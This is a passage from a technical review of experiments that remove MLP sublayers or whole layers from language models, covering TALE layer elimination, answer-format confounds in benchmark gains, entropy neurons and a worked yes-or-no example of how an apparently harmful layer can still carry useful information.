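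The effect of removing components also differs between tasks in Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components that carry information along the text in a running summary. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed all the attention components in the middle third of the model, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Removing the state-space components in the first third cut MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing, while removing those in the last third left it at 53.8%. Removing the early state-space components also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 22.3% to 24.8%. But the model had lost most of its ability on the other tests, so this rise is weak evidence that those components are harmful.

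### Experiments that removed only the MLP

The results above do not isolate the MLP, but Nepal and colleagues also removed the attention and the MLP of a layer separately in the Instruct versions of their two models. Of the three layers most critical for maths, only Llama's layer 18 owed its importance almost entirely to its MLP. Removing that MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention did very little. At Llama's layer 15 and Qwen's layer 23, both sublayers contributed.

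Removing an early MLP (layer 1 in Qwen or layer 2 in Llama) caused complete failure, while removing the attention in the same layer did less damage. The failure may be partly due to replacing the MLP's output with zeros. If these MLPs write massive activations, as the early MLP in Llama 2 7B does, replacing their output with its mean may do much less damage.

Lee tested the newest model in these experiments, Gemma-4-12B, on the liver-lesion task described earlier. Zeroing the MLPs of layers 4–6 at image tokens raised the loss by 0.621 and made all 80 answers less probable. Zeroing groups of three between layers 10 and 24 raised it by 0.011 to 0.082. Zeroing late MLPs was again harmful. Removing middle MLPs does little harm only at image tokens, as the earlier results for layers 19–21 showed.

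*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) ablated single MLPs in five models that had made sign errors in maths, such as writing a plus for a minus. It measured how far the logit of the sign the model wrote exceeded that of the other sign. In four of the models, no single MLP ablation reduced this margin by more than 0.63 logits. In the fifth, a large Llama model, MLPs at layers 77–79 had much larger effects, up to 3.46 logits on one type of problem.

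Ablating several late MLPs together reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three of the five models, a larger reduction than 40 random sets of five layers produced. This means that the late MLPs together supported the wrong sign on these problems. The usual test, which zeroes one MLP and counts correct answers, could easily miss an effect that several layers share.

### Removing layers to raise accuracy

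The largest reported gains come from a method that looks for them. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, introduced Task-Aware Layer Elimination, or TALE, which removes whole layers in these steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of the intact model on a validation set for one task.
2. Remove each remaining layer in turn, measure accuracy again, and put the layer back.
3. Permanently delete the layer whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
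4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened model, and stop when accuracy falls more than 8% below the original.

TALE's best model is the most accurate one it finds along the way. The method is greedy, so it makes the best single deletion at each step and never reconsiders it. It could miss a pair of layers whose removal helps only when both are gone.

Naim and colleagues tested nine tasks on five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.5B, Mistral 7B and Lucie 7B, a French-English model. All were Instruct versions. Accuracy rose on every task in every model. For Llama, the results were as follows, with layers numbered from 1:

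| Task | Intact model | Best model | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Hard (longer school maths problems) | 39.0% | 59.0% | 3 |
| BIG-Bench (true-or-false logic) | 77.2% | 85.6% | 14, 20, 22, 28, 29 |
| MMLU | 48.8% | 53.8% | 21 |
| MATH500 | 25.4% | 28.2% | 11, 22 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.0% | 90.4% | 19, 20, 21, 29, 32 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 79.4% | 80.6% | 19, 20, 23, 27 |
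| CommonsenseQA | 72.9% | 73.8% | 19, 23, 28 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 85.4% | 85.9% | 21, 23, 28 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.8% | 54.1% | 23, 24, 26, 32 |

(The text of the paper gives the gain on ARC-Challenge as 1.6%, slightly more than the 1.2 points here.)

Removing layers in roughly the last third of the model improved accuracy on most tasks, while maths improved when early or middle layers were removed. The best layers to remove depended on the task. When Naim and colleagues removed only the four layers that recurred across most of the common-sense tasks, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 64.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 54.2% to 50.6% on Winogrande.

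Choosing layers and reporting scores on the same questions would inflate the gains. Naim and colleagues say they selected layers on a held-out part of the data, so the reported scores should come from other questions. It is unclear how they did this for MATH500, which has only 500 problems, because they report using validation sets of 500 to 1,500. The selection was at least stable, since TALE removed the same single layer from Llama for GSM8K with 200, 500 or 1,000 validation examples.

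The reported uncertainty is less reassuring, because the 59.0% score's standard deviation of 0.30 points measures variation across random seeds, not across different sets of questions. A second table uses another split of the data, and many of its GSM8K-Hard scores, such as 37.08%, 19.10%, 11.24% and 6.74%, are multiples of 1/89, which suggests a test set of 89 questions or a small multiple of 89. With 89 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points.

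### Why the 39% baseline looks too low

A gain of 20 points is too large to be luck, even on a small test. But the intact Llama model's score of 39.0% is surprisingly low. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports 79.3% for the same model on GSM8K, and 89.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which scores only 43.8% in the TALE experiments. Some of the difference is because GSM8K-Hard is harder, as it contains only problems with more than five premises.

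Much of the rest probably comes from the test conditions. The prompt asked for complete step-by-step reasoning, then the final answer after a special marker, but Naim and colleagues limited each response to 200 tokens. A problem with six or more premises can easily need more than that. A model that runs out of tokens before it writes the answer presumably scores zero, even if its reasoning is correct. Removing a layer could therefore raise accuracy just by making the model write shorter solutions or use the marker more consistently.

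TALE's results with worked examples in the prompt support this explanation. With eight examples, the intact Llama model scored 60.67% on GSM8K-Hard, and TALE found no layer worth removing. That score is 54/89, so it probably comes from the second split, where, without examples, the model scored 15.07% intact and 37.08% with layer 3 removed. If so, the examples raised accuracy about twice as much as removing the layer did. This is not proof, because examples can improve reasoning as well as format. Counting the responses that hit the limit, with and without layer 3, would largely settle the question.

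Other scores show the same problem. On the multiple-choice tasks, the model could generate only one token, and anything but the expected symbol counted as wrong. Lucie's MMLU score rose from 13.0% to 54.0% after it lost eight layers. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the intact model must often have failed to produce a valid letter. Llama scored 53.8% on Winogrande when it had to generate its answer, but 75.9% when the experimenters compared the probabilities of the two options.

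A similar result turned out to depend on answer format. A system called Polar uses a small neural network to choose, for each question, which layers of a language model to skip or repeat. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* and found that, under the original conditions, the network's gains came from fixing the format of the answers. Using one fixed choice of layers for all questions worked better than using the network. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the network's first choice in all six models was to run every layer normally.

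Format does not explain all of TALE's gains. Naim and colleagues also scored Llama by the probabilities of the answer options, where format cannot matter in the same way. The best shortened models still gained 5.2 points on BoolQ, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 on both HellaSwag and Winogrande. With examples in the prompt, removing one layer raised accuracy on MATH500 from 44.0% to 49.0%. These gains better indicate how much a layer can harm accuracy than the 20-point gain on GSM8K-Hard does, though they need the paired tests described earlier.

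The gains also shrank when the model had already learned the task. Naim and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several tasks and then applied TALE again:

| Model and task | Gain from TALE before fine-tuning | Gain from TALE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 22.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
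| Llama 3.1 8B, Winogrande | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, MMLU | 8.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Winogrande | 2.0 points | 0.1 points |

Fine-tuning both teaches a model the expected format and adjusts its layers to the task, so we cannot tell from the table which mattered more. But the results fit the earlier suggestion that ordinary fine-tuning, without any special loss, makes harmful layers rarer.

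### Layers at which information about the answer drops

Naim and colleagues tried to explain their gains with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the stream X_ℓ after layer ℓ and the correct answer Y,

I(X_ℓ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_ℓ)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(Y | X_ℓ) is the uncertainty that remains once X_ℓ is known. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so they estimated it by training a classifier to predict the answer from X_ℓ.

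The estimate of information about the answer dropped sharply at many layers. TALE had removed some of these layers, and after their removal the estimate at the next layer was higher. When Naim and colleagues removed every layer at which the estimate dropped, performance became very poor. They conclude that some of the drops are necessary for the model to work.

Each layer computes its output entirely from the stream that enters it, so by a basic theorem the true mutual information between the whole stream and the answer cannot increase with depth. The estimated curves do rise at some layers, so they must partly reflect how easily the classifier can decode the answer at the positions it sees. A layer may lower the estimate by rewriting information in a form that the classifier decodes badly but later layers use well. Removing that layer would then take away a step that the model needs.

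The rule also removes many layers at once, and TALE's results show accuracy falling after the first few deletions. An experimenter could remove the same number of layers at random and compare the damage, to separate the effect of how many layers are removed from the effect of which ones.

### Do studies of the same model name the same layers?

Llama 3.1 8B offers the best comparison. *When Less is More*, a blog post from January 2026, gives the GSM8K accuracy of this model after the removal of each of its 32 layers. Its method is well documented: whole layers, five worked examples in the prompt, 100 problems and an exact match with the correct number. With the numbering of all three sources converted to start from 0, the results compare as follows:

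| Source | Task | Most damaging to remove | Removal raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | GSM8K and MATH500 | The first two layers, 15, 18 | None named |
| *When Less is More* | GSM8K | 0, 1, 31, then 13, 15, 18 | 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 29 |
| Naim and colleagues | GSM8K-Hard, no examples | Not listed | 2 |
| Naim and colleagues | GSM8K-Hard, eight examples | Not listed | None |
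| Naim and colleagues | MATH500, no examples | Not listed | 10 and 21 together |

The blog post and Nepal and colleagues agree well on which layers are useful. Apart from the first two layers and the last, layers 13, 15 and 18 were the most damaging to remove in the blog post, leaving accuracy at 10% or 11%. These three include both of the layers that Nepal and colleagues had named. The chance that three layers drawn at random from the other 29 would include both is 3/406, or less than 1%.

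The blog post and TALE found different layers to be harmful. The largest gain in the blog post came from removing layer 28, which raised accuracy from 48% to 59%. TALE selected layer 2 (in this numbering) for removal on GSM8K-Hard, but removing that layer lowered accuracy by 19 points in the blog post. The blog post seems to use the base model and TALE the Instruct version, and the prompts and problems also differ. Still, the layers most critical for maths were the same in the base and Instruct versions, so a layer that really harms mathematical reasoning might be expected to do so in both.

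The gain at layer 28 may also be luck. The blog post gives it a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +25 points, but cites gains at several neighbouring layers as support. On average, removing one of layers 22 to 29 raised accuracy by only 2 points. If none of these eight removals had an effect, and each difference had a standard error of 7 points, as the post estimates, the largest of eight independent results would average about 10 points. All eight are also compared with the same intact score of 48%, so if that score was slightly low by chance, every removal would look better.

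TALE and the blog post disagree in the same way about Mistral 7B, though they used slightly different versions of the model. TALE removed layers 5 and 21 (again counted from 0) for GSM8K-Hard, whereas in the blog post removing them separately lowered accuracy by 9 and 6 points. For Qwen 2.5 7B, *PragWorld* suppressed the MLPs it found harmful for its yes-or-no questions, and TALE removed four whole layers for BoolQ. The two sets have one layer number in common. Two random sets of four from 28 layers would share 0.57 on average, so a single match is no sign of agreement.

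For Qwen3-8B, two studies again point to layer 6 as useful. Song and colleagues found that removing it was among the most damaging removals on GSM8K. On questions from a harder version of MMLU, Westerhoff and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they skipped blocks of layers that crossed a boundary at layer 6. Skipping layers after about layer 25 made little difference on those questions.

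The effect of removing the last layer depends on the model and the task. In the blog post, removing it cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy to 2% but raised Mistral's by 3 points. TALE removed the same layer from Llama to improve accuracy on ARC-Easy and Winogrande, where the model had to produce only a single token. A layer that is essential for writing a long solution may be unnecessary for choosing one symbol.

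Harmful layers are hardest to find when the measure is perplexity on general text. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that removing any one of 21 of 31 layers in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5, but even the least damaging removal raised it by 0.22. In the blog post, each of the 32 removals also raised Llama's perplexity. Removing layer 11 raised it the least but lowered the GSM8K score by 26 points. Training directly minimises the loss on general text, so removing a layer has little room to improve it.

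Lucie is an exception. When Naim and colleagues removed about a tenth of the model, using perplexity to choose the layers, Lucie's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 46.1 to 36.4, while Llama's rose slightly from 24.6 to 24.9. The version of Lucie they tested had been further trained for conversation, which may have made it worse at predicting encyclopedia articles and left more room for improvement.

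## Why can a model score higher with an MLP sublayer removed?

Some gains are due to chance. A real gain has at least four possible causes: the MLP may help on most text but hurt on this task, change the model's confidence, make the model more likely to follow misleading context, or disrupt the format of the answer. The evidence for these causes varies in strength, and much of it comes from experiments that removed something other than a whole MLP.

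### Lower average loss, lower accuracy on one task

Training minimises a model's average loss over widely varied text, and any one benchmark resembles only a small part of it. Suppose that part is 0.1% of the text. An MLP that raises the loss by 1 nat there but lowers it by 0.01 nats everywhere else still lowers the average by about 0.009 nats. Training will tend to keep this MLP unless it reaches weights that remove the harm and keep the benefit.

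Such a change may not exist, because everything a model computes has to share the same limited residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) studies this in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. Without normalisation, the direct path from an input token to the logits is a fixed product of matrices. For each pair of tokens, this product gives one number, called a virtual weight, which the first token adds to the logit of the second. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million virtual weights, but the model cannot set each one independently because they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 coordinates.

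They also split the paths through attention and the MLP into about 331 million virtual weights, using a substitute for the MLP that is easier to interpret. They measured each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, estimated as a KL divergence. Helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

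For a weight that adds an amount b to the logit of token j, removing it changes the loss at one position by

Δ = ln(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−b))) + b · 1[j comes next]

where p_j is the model's probability for j. Take b = 2 and p_j = 0.01. If another token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.009. If j comes next, removing it raises the loss by 1.99. The weight therefore helps on average if j comes next more than about 0.43% of the time, even though it does slight harm at nearly every other position.

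Some weights only increase the loss. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The second term of the formula is therefore always zero for this weight, so the weight raises the loss whenever it has any effect. But its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", so removing it would have reduced the loss very little.

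Most weights are harder to classify because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used 1 billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. A weight's effect was often positive in some batches of 16,384 tokens and negative in others, even when its overall average was clearly positive. The averages were also tiny, with a mean of about 0.00000004 nats per token among weights with positive helpfulness. If the effect of such a weight had a standard deviation of 0.0005 nats across tokens, it would take about 600 million tokens to distinguish it from zero at the 95% level.

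About 48% of the sampled weights were helpful and about 40% were harmful, though many had effects too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the others, and a large majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful.

These results do not transfer directly to whole MLPs. No change to the model's own parameters is equivalent to removing a virtual weight, and zeroing an MLP removes a vast number of virtual weights at once, whose combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Since the helpful weights outweigh the harmful ones, a whole MLP would probably still lower the loss on ordinary text. The model also has no later layers whose outputs a removal could change, and the experiment measured loss on text like the training data instead of task accuracy. The experiment does show that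 training can leave harmful connections in place, and that the same connection can help on one input and hurt on another.

### Signs of the same conflict in larger models

In larger models, the layers that matter least for average loss can be essential for a task. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fitted a linear map to make up for each gap. They removed whole layers and chose them in different ways, two of which gave these results:

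| Model | How they chose the layers | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None removed | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest loss on Wikipedia text | 22.6 | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Output most similar to input | 39.4 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | None removed | 15.0 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Lowest loss on Wikipedia text | 21.9 | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Output most similar to input | 48.2 | 68.4% |

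Choosing layers by loss removed middle layers that the MMLU exam depends on, and accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing them by similarity removed deep layers, which raised the loss more but lowered MMLU accuracy much less. The experiment shows that the layers that matter for loss can differ from those that matter for accuracy. It does not show that any layer was harmful, because none of the shortened models beat the intact one.

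In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report gains from removing part of a layer and suggest this kind of conflict as the cause. They think each layer learns a compromise across many tasks, which can add noise to a particular one. They zeroed the attention in one layer at a time in models that take images and text. In the 32-layer model LLaVA-Next, 54.1% of the tasks in one benchmark improved by more than 5% when the attention in some layer was zeroed.

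That figure benefits from luck, because each task had 32 chances to improve. Liu and colleagues also chose one layer per task using 10, 15 or 20 examples, then tested that choice on other questions. Across ten tasks, the average gain was 2.7 to 5.4 points for LLaVA-Next, while the average change for a smaller Qwen model ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.7. They focused on tasks the models did badly on, so gains on typical tasks may be smaller still. However, scores on tasks that need similar skills, such as arithmetic and geometry, tended to change in similar ways when each layer was removed, which is hard to explain by chance.

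They left the MLPs intact because zeroing even one had made performance collapse in early trials, often with incoherent output. *PragWorld* found gains from zeroing single MLPs, so this collapse does not happen in every model and layer.

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to zeroing a full MLP sublayer. They scored each MLP neuron by how much it raised the logit of the model's top answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They then zeroed the top-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer, using about ten examples to choose the layer and the percentage. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.7% on MMLU and by 7.6 points on the yes-or-no test BoolQ. Zeroing random neurons generally did not improve accuracy.

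The random control is good evidence that these neurons were harmful on these tests. Ali and colleagues attribute the harm to mechanisms that help on some datasets but lead to wrong answers on others. Confirming this would require showing that the same neurons help on other text. Alternatively, a neuron that raises the highest logit could favour one answer option, such as A, whatever the question.

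The conflict may arise between inputs even when a model is trained on only one task. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to predict the values of linear functions from examples in the prompt, and some layers still made its predictions worse, which seems to count against a conflict between tasks. But they illustrate the harm with one function, f(x) = x, whereas training averaged the loss over many functions. A layer could help on most of them and hurt on this one.

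### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons in the last MLP mainly affect how confident the model is and have little effect on which token it ranks first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these "entropy neurons" work. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The neurons add large vectors to the residual stream in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 small, these are about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions.

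The vectors still lengthen the stream, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. Let W be the output matrix, x the stream without the neuron's contribution, and σ the divisor for x. If the neuron adds a vector v with W · v ≈ 0, and the divisor grows to σ′, then

new logits = W · (x + v) / σ′ ≈ (σ / σ′) · old logits

All logits shrink by the same factor. If σ′ is twice σ, a margin of 2 between the logits of two answers becomes 1, and the probability of the leading answer falls from 88% to 73% when only those two are counted. Removing the neuron reverses the shrinkage and makes the model more confident.

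To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured how much the loss changed, first with the final normalisation free to adjust and then with its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

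An entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. On a task that the model usually gets right, removing the neuron could therefore lower the loss without changing any answers, which would make the neuron look harmful by that measure.

With RMSNorm, as explained earlier, rescaling after the last layer cannot change the leading token. It can change accuracy in other circumstances:

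- LayerNorm adds a learned bias, which contributes a fixed amount to each logit. Suppose the rescaled part favours "yes" by 0.2 and the fixed part favours "no" by 0.3, so the model answers "no". If removing the neuron doubles the rescaled part to 0.4, the answer becomes "yes".
- When each answer option has several tokens, the experimenter usually adds up their log-probabilities. Rescaling the logits at each token can change which total is highest.
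- When the model samples its answers at random, greater confidence makes it choose its leading token more often, which helps if that token is usually correct.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which directly raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. If f_A and f_B are the frequencies of two answers, such a neuron changes the margin of A over B by c · ln(f_A / f_B), where c depends on how active the neuron is. If "no" were twice as common as "yes" and c were 0.5, the neuron would shift the margin towards "no" by 0.35 logits. Removing it could change the model's answer when the margin is small.

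Later work shows that removing entropy neurons sometimes changes the leading answer too. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement and then had them complete the same sentence. Given "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", for example, the small model Phi-1.5 still produced "English". When the researchers set 12 entropy neurons in its last MLP to their average activations, the output changed to "Japanese".

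Such changes were rare. On some prompts, Phi-1.5 had first given neither the false answer nor the one it had learned in training. Removing entropy neurons made it switch to the false answer on 2.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were removed. Llama 3 8B switched on 6.2%. Among prompts that Phi-1.5 had first answered from its training, it switched on only 0.4%. In Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, removing entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than about 99% of random removals did. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, the figure was only 91% to 92.5%, which is weak evidence.

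Llama 3 8B uses RMSNorm, and Tighidet and colleagues always took the token with the highest logit, so rescaling alone cannot have changed the model's answers. The neurons they selected must therefore also affect the logits directly to some extent. The change also made the model copy false statements more often in these experiments, so it would lower accuracy on a test of facts.

Fine-tuning seems to leave entropy neurons largely unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in the last MLP of each model and found that base models and their post-trained versions mostly shared the same ones. Changes in these neurons are therefore unlikely to explain why harmful layers become rarer after fine-tuning.

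### Following misleading context

A model can also go wrong by imitating mistakes in its prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. In one condition, they switched the labels consistently, so that every positive review might carry the label "negative". They then zeroed the later part of each model, or only its attention heads or MLPs. Average accuracy over 14 datasets, with false labels in the prompt, was as follows:

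| Model | Intact | Late layers zeroed | Late attention zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, zeroing the late attention sublayers gave almost all of the 10-point gain. Zeroing the late MLPs gave 0.6 points, well within the standard error of about 1.5. The gains in GPT-2 XL were smaller, and GPT-NeoX barely changed.

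This is expected because the false labels are at earlier positions in the prompt, and only attention moves information between positions. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads in GPT-J that attend to the false labels of similar examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false labels by 38.9%.

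With correct labels in the prompt, zeroing the late layers of GPT-J lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. Zeroing the late MLPs of GPT-NeoX lowered it from 61.7% to 56.8%, so those MLPs were useful when the labels were correct. The researchers say that GPT-2 XL benefited from losing its late layers or late attention even with correct labels, but their averages fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.7% without the late layers and 54.1% without late attention. They also report that stopping at the layer where correct and false prompts begin to diverge helped on most datasets, even with correct labels. They suggest that what the models learned in training may not match the classification task, which would be another case of the conflict between average loss and accuracy.

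Whether following the false labels is a mistake depends partly on the scoring. If someone consistently labels positive reviews "negative", a model could reasonably infer that the words have swapped meanings, but the experimenters count answers based on that inference as wrong. To check whether the models were only learning new names for the classes, they replaced the labels on a set of film reviews with "A" and "B". Stopping early had given better-than-chance accuracy with the switched labels but did not with "A" and "B", so the ordinary meanings of the labels did matter.

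Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern in more models. Most research on MLPs since then has pointed to the opposite effect, in which MLPs limit the influence of context. The entropy neurons in the last MLP are one example. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found that attention heads that continue repeated text also activate an entropy neuron, which lowers the model's confidence in the repetition. Removing such a neuron gives misleading context more influence.

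*ParamMute* (2025) studies the opposite problem, in which the prompt contains the right information but the model answers from what it learned in training. These unfaithful answers coincided with unusually high MLP activity in certain layers, and suppressing those MLPs made the answers less likely. Overriding the prompt is the more plausible way for an MLP to lower accuracy, since MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Suppressing an MLP could then raise accuracy when the prompt is right and lower it when the prompt is wrong. The accuracy test is still needed, because an unfaithful answer can become less likely without the correct one becoming more likely.

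### Repairing the format of the answer

Some of the gains from removing whole layers, described earlier, probably came from better answer format. To separate format from correctness, let v be the share of questions on which the model gives a valid answer, and c the share of those valid answers that are correct. Accuracy is then A = v · c, and removing a layer changes it by

A_ℓ − A_0 = c_0 · (v_ℓ − v_0) + v_ℓ · (c_ℓ − c_0)

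The first term is the gain from giving more valid answers, and the second is the gain from getting a larger share of them right. In the experiments of Naim and colleagues, Lucie's MMLU score rose from 13% to 54%. If Lucie had been right on 54% of its valid answers all along, it could have scored 13% by giving valid answers to only 24% of the questions. The entire gain could then come from the format. The split is only approximate, because the questions a model gives valid answers to may be easier than the rest.

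The strongest sign of a format effect is still that worked examples eliminated Llama 3.1 8B's gain on school maths problems. But the same model gained on other tasks even with examples. On BIG-Bench's true-or-false logic problems, five examples should have made the required answer format clear, yet removing five layers raised accuracy from 70.0% to 83.6%. On the harder school science questions, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 83.1%. Missing or invalid answers are unlikely to explain these gains, though the examples themselves may have biased the intact model towards one answer.

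Su and colleagues show how to check the answer format directly. After they removed ten layers from Qwen3-14B, two of the shortened models scored close to 24% on MMLU, which is about chance. The model whose removed layers were chosen by loss put at least 80% of its probability on the four answer letters and gave no letter more than 56% of the time. It still followed the format but had lost the ability to choose correctly. The other model put only 6% of its probability on the letters, and its most probable letter was A on 80% of the questions, so its score is a poor measure of the knowledge it retained. Both models had lost accuracy, but the same two measurements would also show whether a gain came from the format.

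### Observations that separate the causes

All four causes can raise the score of a model with a zeroed MLP, but they predict different results in further tests:

| Cause of the gain | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The MLP helps on average and hurts on this task | Zeroing it raises the loss on general text but improves the typical margin on new questions from the task, even with reliable context and a fixed answer format |
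| The MLP regulates confidence | The gain disappears when the experimenter fixes the divisor of the final normalisation, or always takes the token with the highest logit |
| The MLP helps the model follow misleading context | The gain appears when the context is false, and disappears or reverses when the same context is correct or absent |
| The MLP spoils the answer format | The share of valid answers rises, but accuracy does not change on questions that both models answer validly, or when the experimenter compares only the permitted answers |

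The confidence check is fully reliable only for the last MLP. Removing an earlier one also changes the inputs to later layers, and holding the final divisor constant doesn't undo those effects. An MLP that relies on stored knowledge when the prompt contradicts it would show the reverse of the third pattern, so removing it would raise the score when the context is correct.

*PragWorld*'s scoring formula compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a gain cannot come from more answers in the valid format. Phi-3.5-mini uses RMSNorm, so rescaling alone cannot explain why zeroing its last MLP, at layer 31, raised accuracy. A conflict with stored knowledge could still explain the gains, because some of the altered conversations contain details that contradict common sense. If it does, zeroing a harmful MLP should raise accuracy more on those conversations than on the originals.

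## Can a layer that lowers accuracy still carry information the model needs?

It can, because an MLP's output may help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones and also push it towards the same answer on every question. If the push causes more wrong answers than the help prevents, zeroing the MLP raises accuracy. The layer then counts as harmful, even if removing only the push could raise accuracy much more.

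### A worked yes-or-no example

Suppose a test has 400 questions, of which 200 have the correct answer "yes" (the yes items) and 200 have the correct answer "no" (the no items). The model answers "yes" when the margin of "yes" over "no" is above zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the MLP's output does not change what later layers compute and that normalisation has no effect, so the MLP's contribution adds directly to the margin.

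Without the MLP, the margins are spread evenly from −1 to 3 on yes items and from −3 to 1 on no items. Three-quarters of each range lies on the correct side of zero, so accuracy is 75%.

The MLP adds 1 to the margin on yes items and subtracts 1 on no items. This part of its effect carries information because it moves every margin in the right direction. The MLP also subtracts 2.5 from the margin on every item, which is a bias towards "no". In total, it lowers the margin by 1.5 on yes items and by 3.5 on no items.

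| Version of the model | Margins on yes items | Yes items correct | Margins on no items | No items correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP zeroed | −1 to 3 | 75% | −3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Intact | −2.5 to 1.5 | 37.5% | −6.5 to −2.5 | 100% | 68.75% |
| MLP output replaced by its mean | −3.5 to 0.5 | 12.5% | −5.5 to −1.5 | 100% | 56.25% |
| Intact, but "yes" needs only a margin above −2.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 | 100% | −6.5 to −2.5 | 100% | 100% |

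In the intact model, for instance, the yes margins cover 4 units, of which 1.5 lie above zero, and 1.5/4 is 37.5%.

Zeroing the MLP raises accuracy by 6.25 points, so the layer appears harmful under that test. Mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average, lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, so the layer appears useful. The +1 and −1 cancel in the average, so the mean output of −2.5 keeps the bias but removes the information.

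The last row keeps the MLP and moves the decision threshold by 2.5, which cancels the bias and makes every answer correct. Moving the threshold does not help the model without the MLP. Between −1 and 1, raising the threshold makes as many "yes" items wrong as it makes "no" items right, so accuracy stays at 75%, and outside that range it is lower. With the best threshold for each, the model is therefore 25 percentage points more accurate with the "harmful" MLP than without it.

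The label also depends on the mix of questions. If a share p of the items have the answer "yes", the intact model's accuracy is

0.375 · p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 − 0.625 · p

and the zeroed model's is still 75%. The layer tests as harmful only if p is above 0.4. On a test with 30% yes items, the intact model would score 81.25%, and the same MLP would test as useful.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, calls the two things that the MLP changes here sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a judge's evidence separates two classes, and the criterion is the judge's tendency to give one answer rather than the other. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the theory to language models. Sensitivity is often measured as the chance that a random yes item has a higher margin than a random no item. In the example, this chance is 87.5% without the MLP and 100%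 with it. Mean ablation also gives 87.5%, because shifting every margin by the same amount doesn't change their order.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

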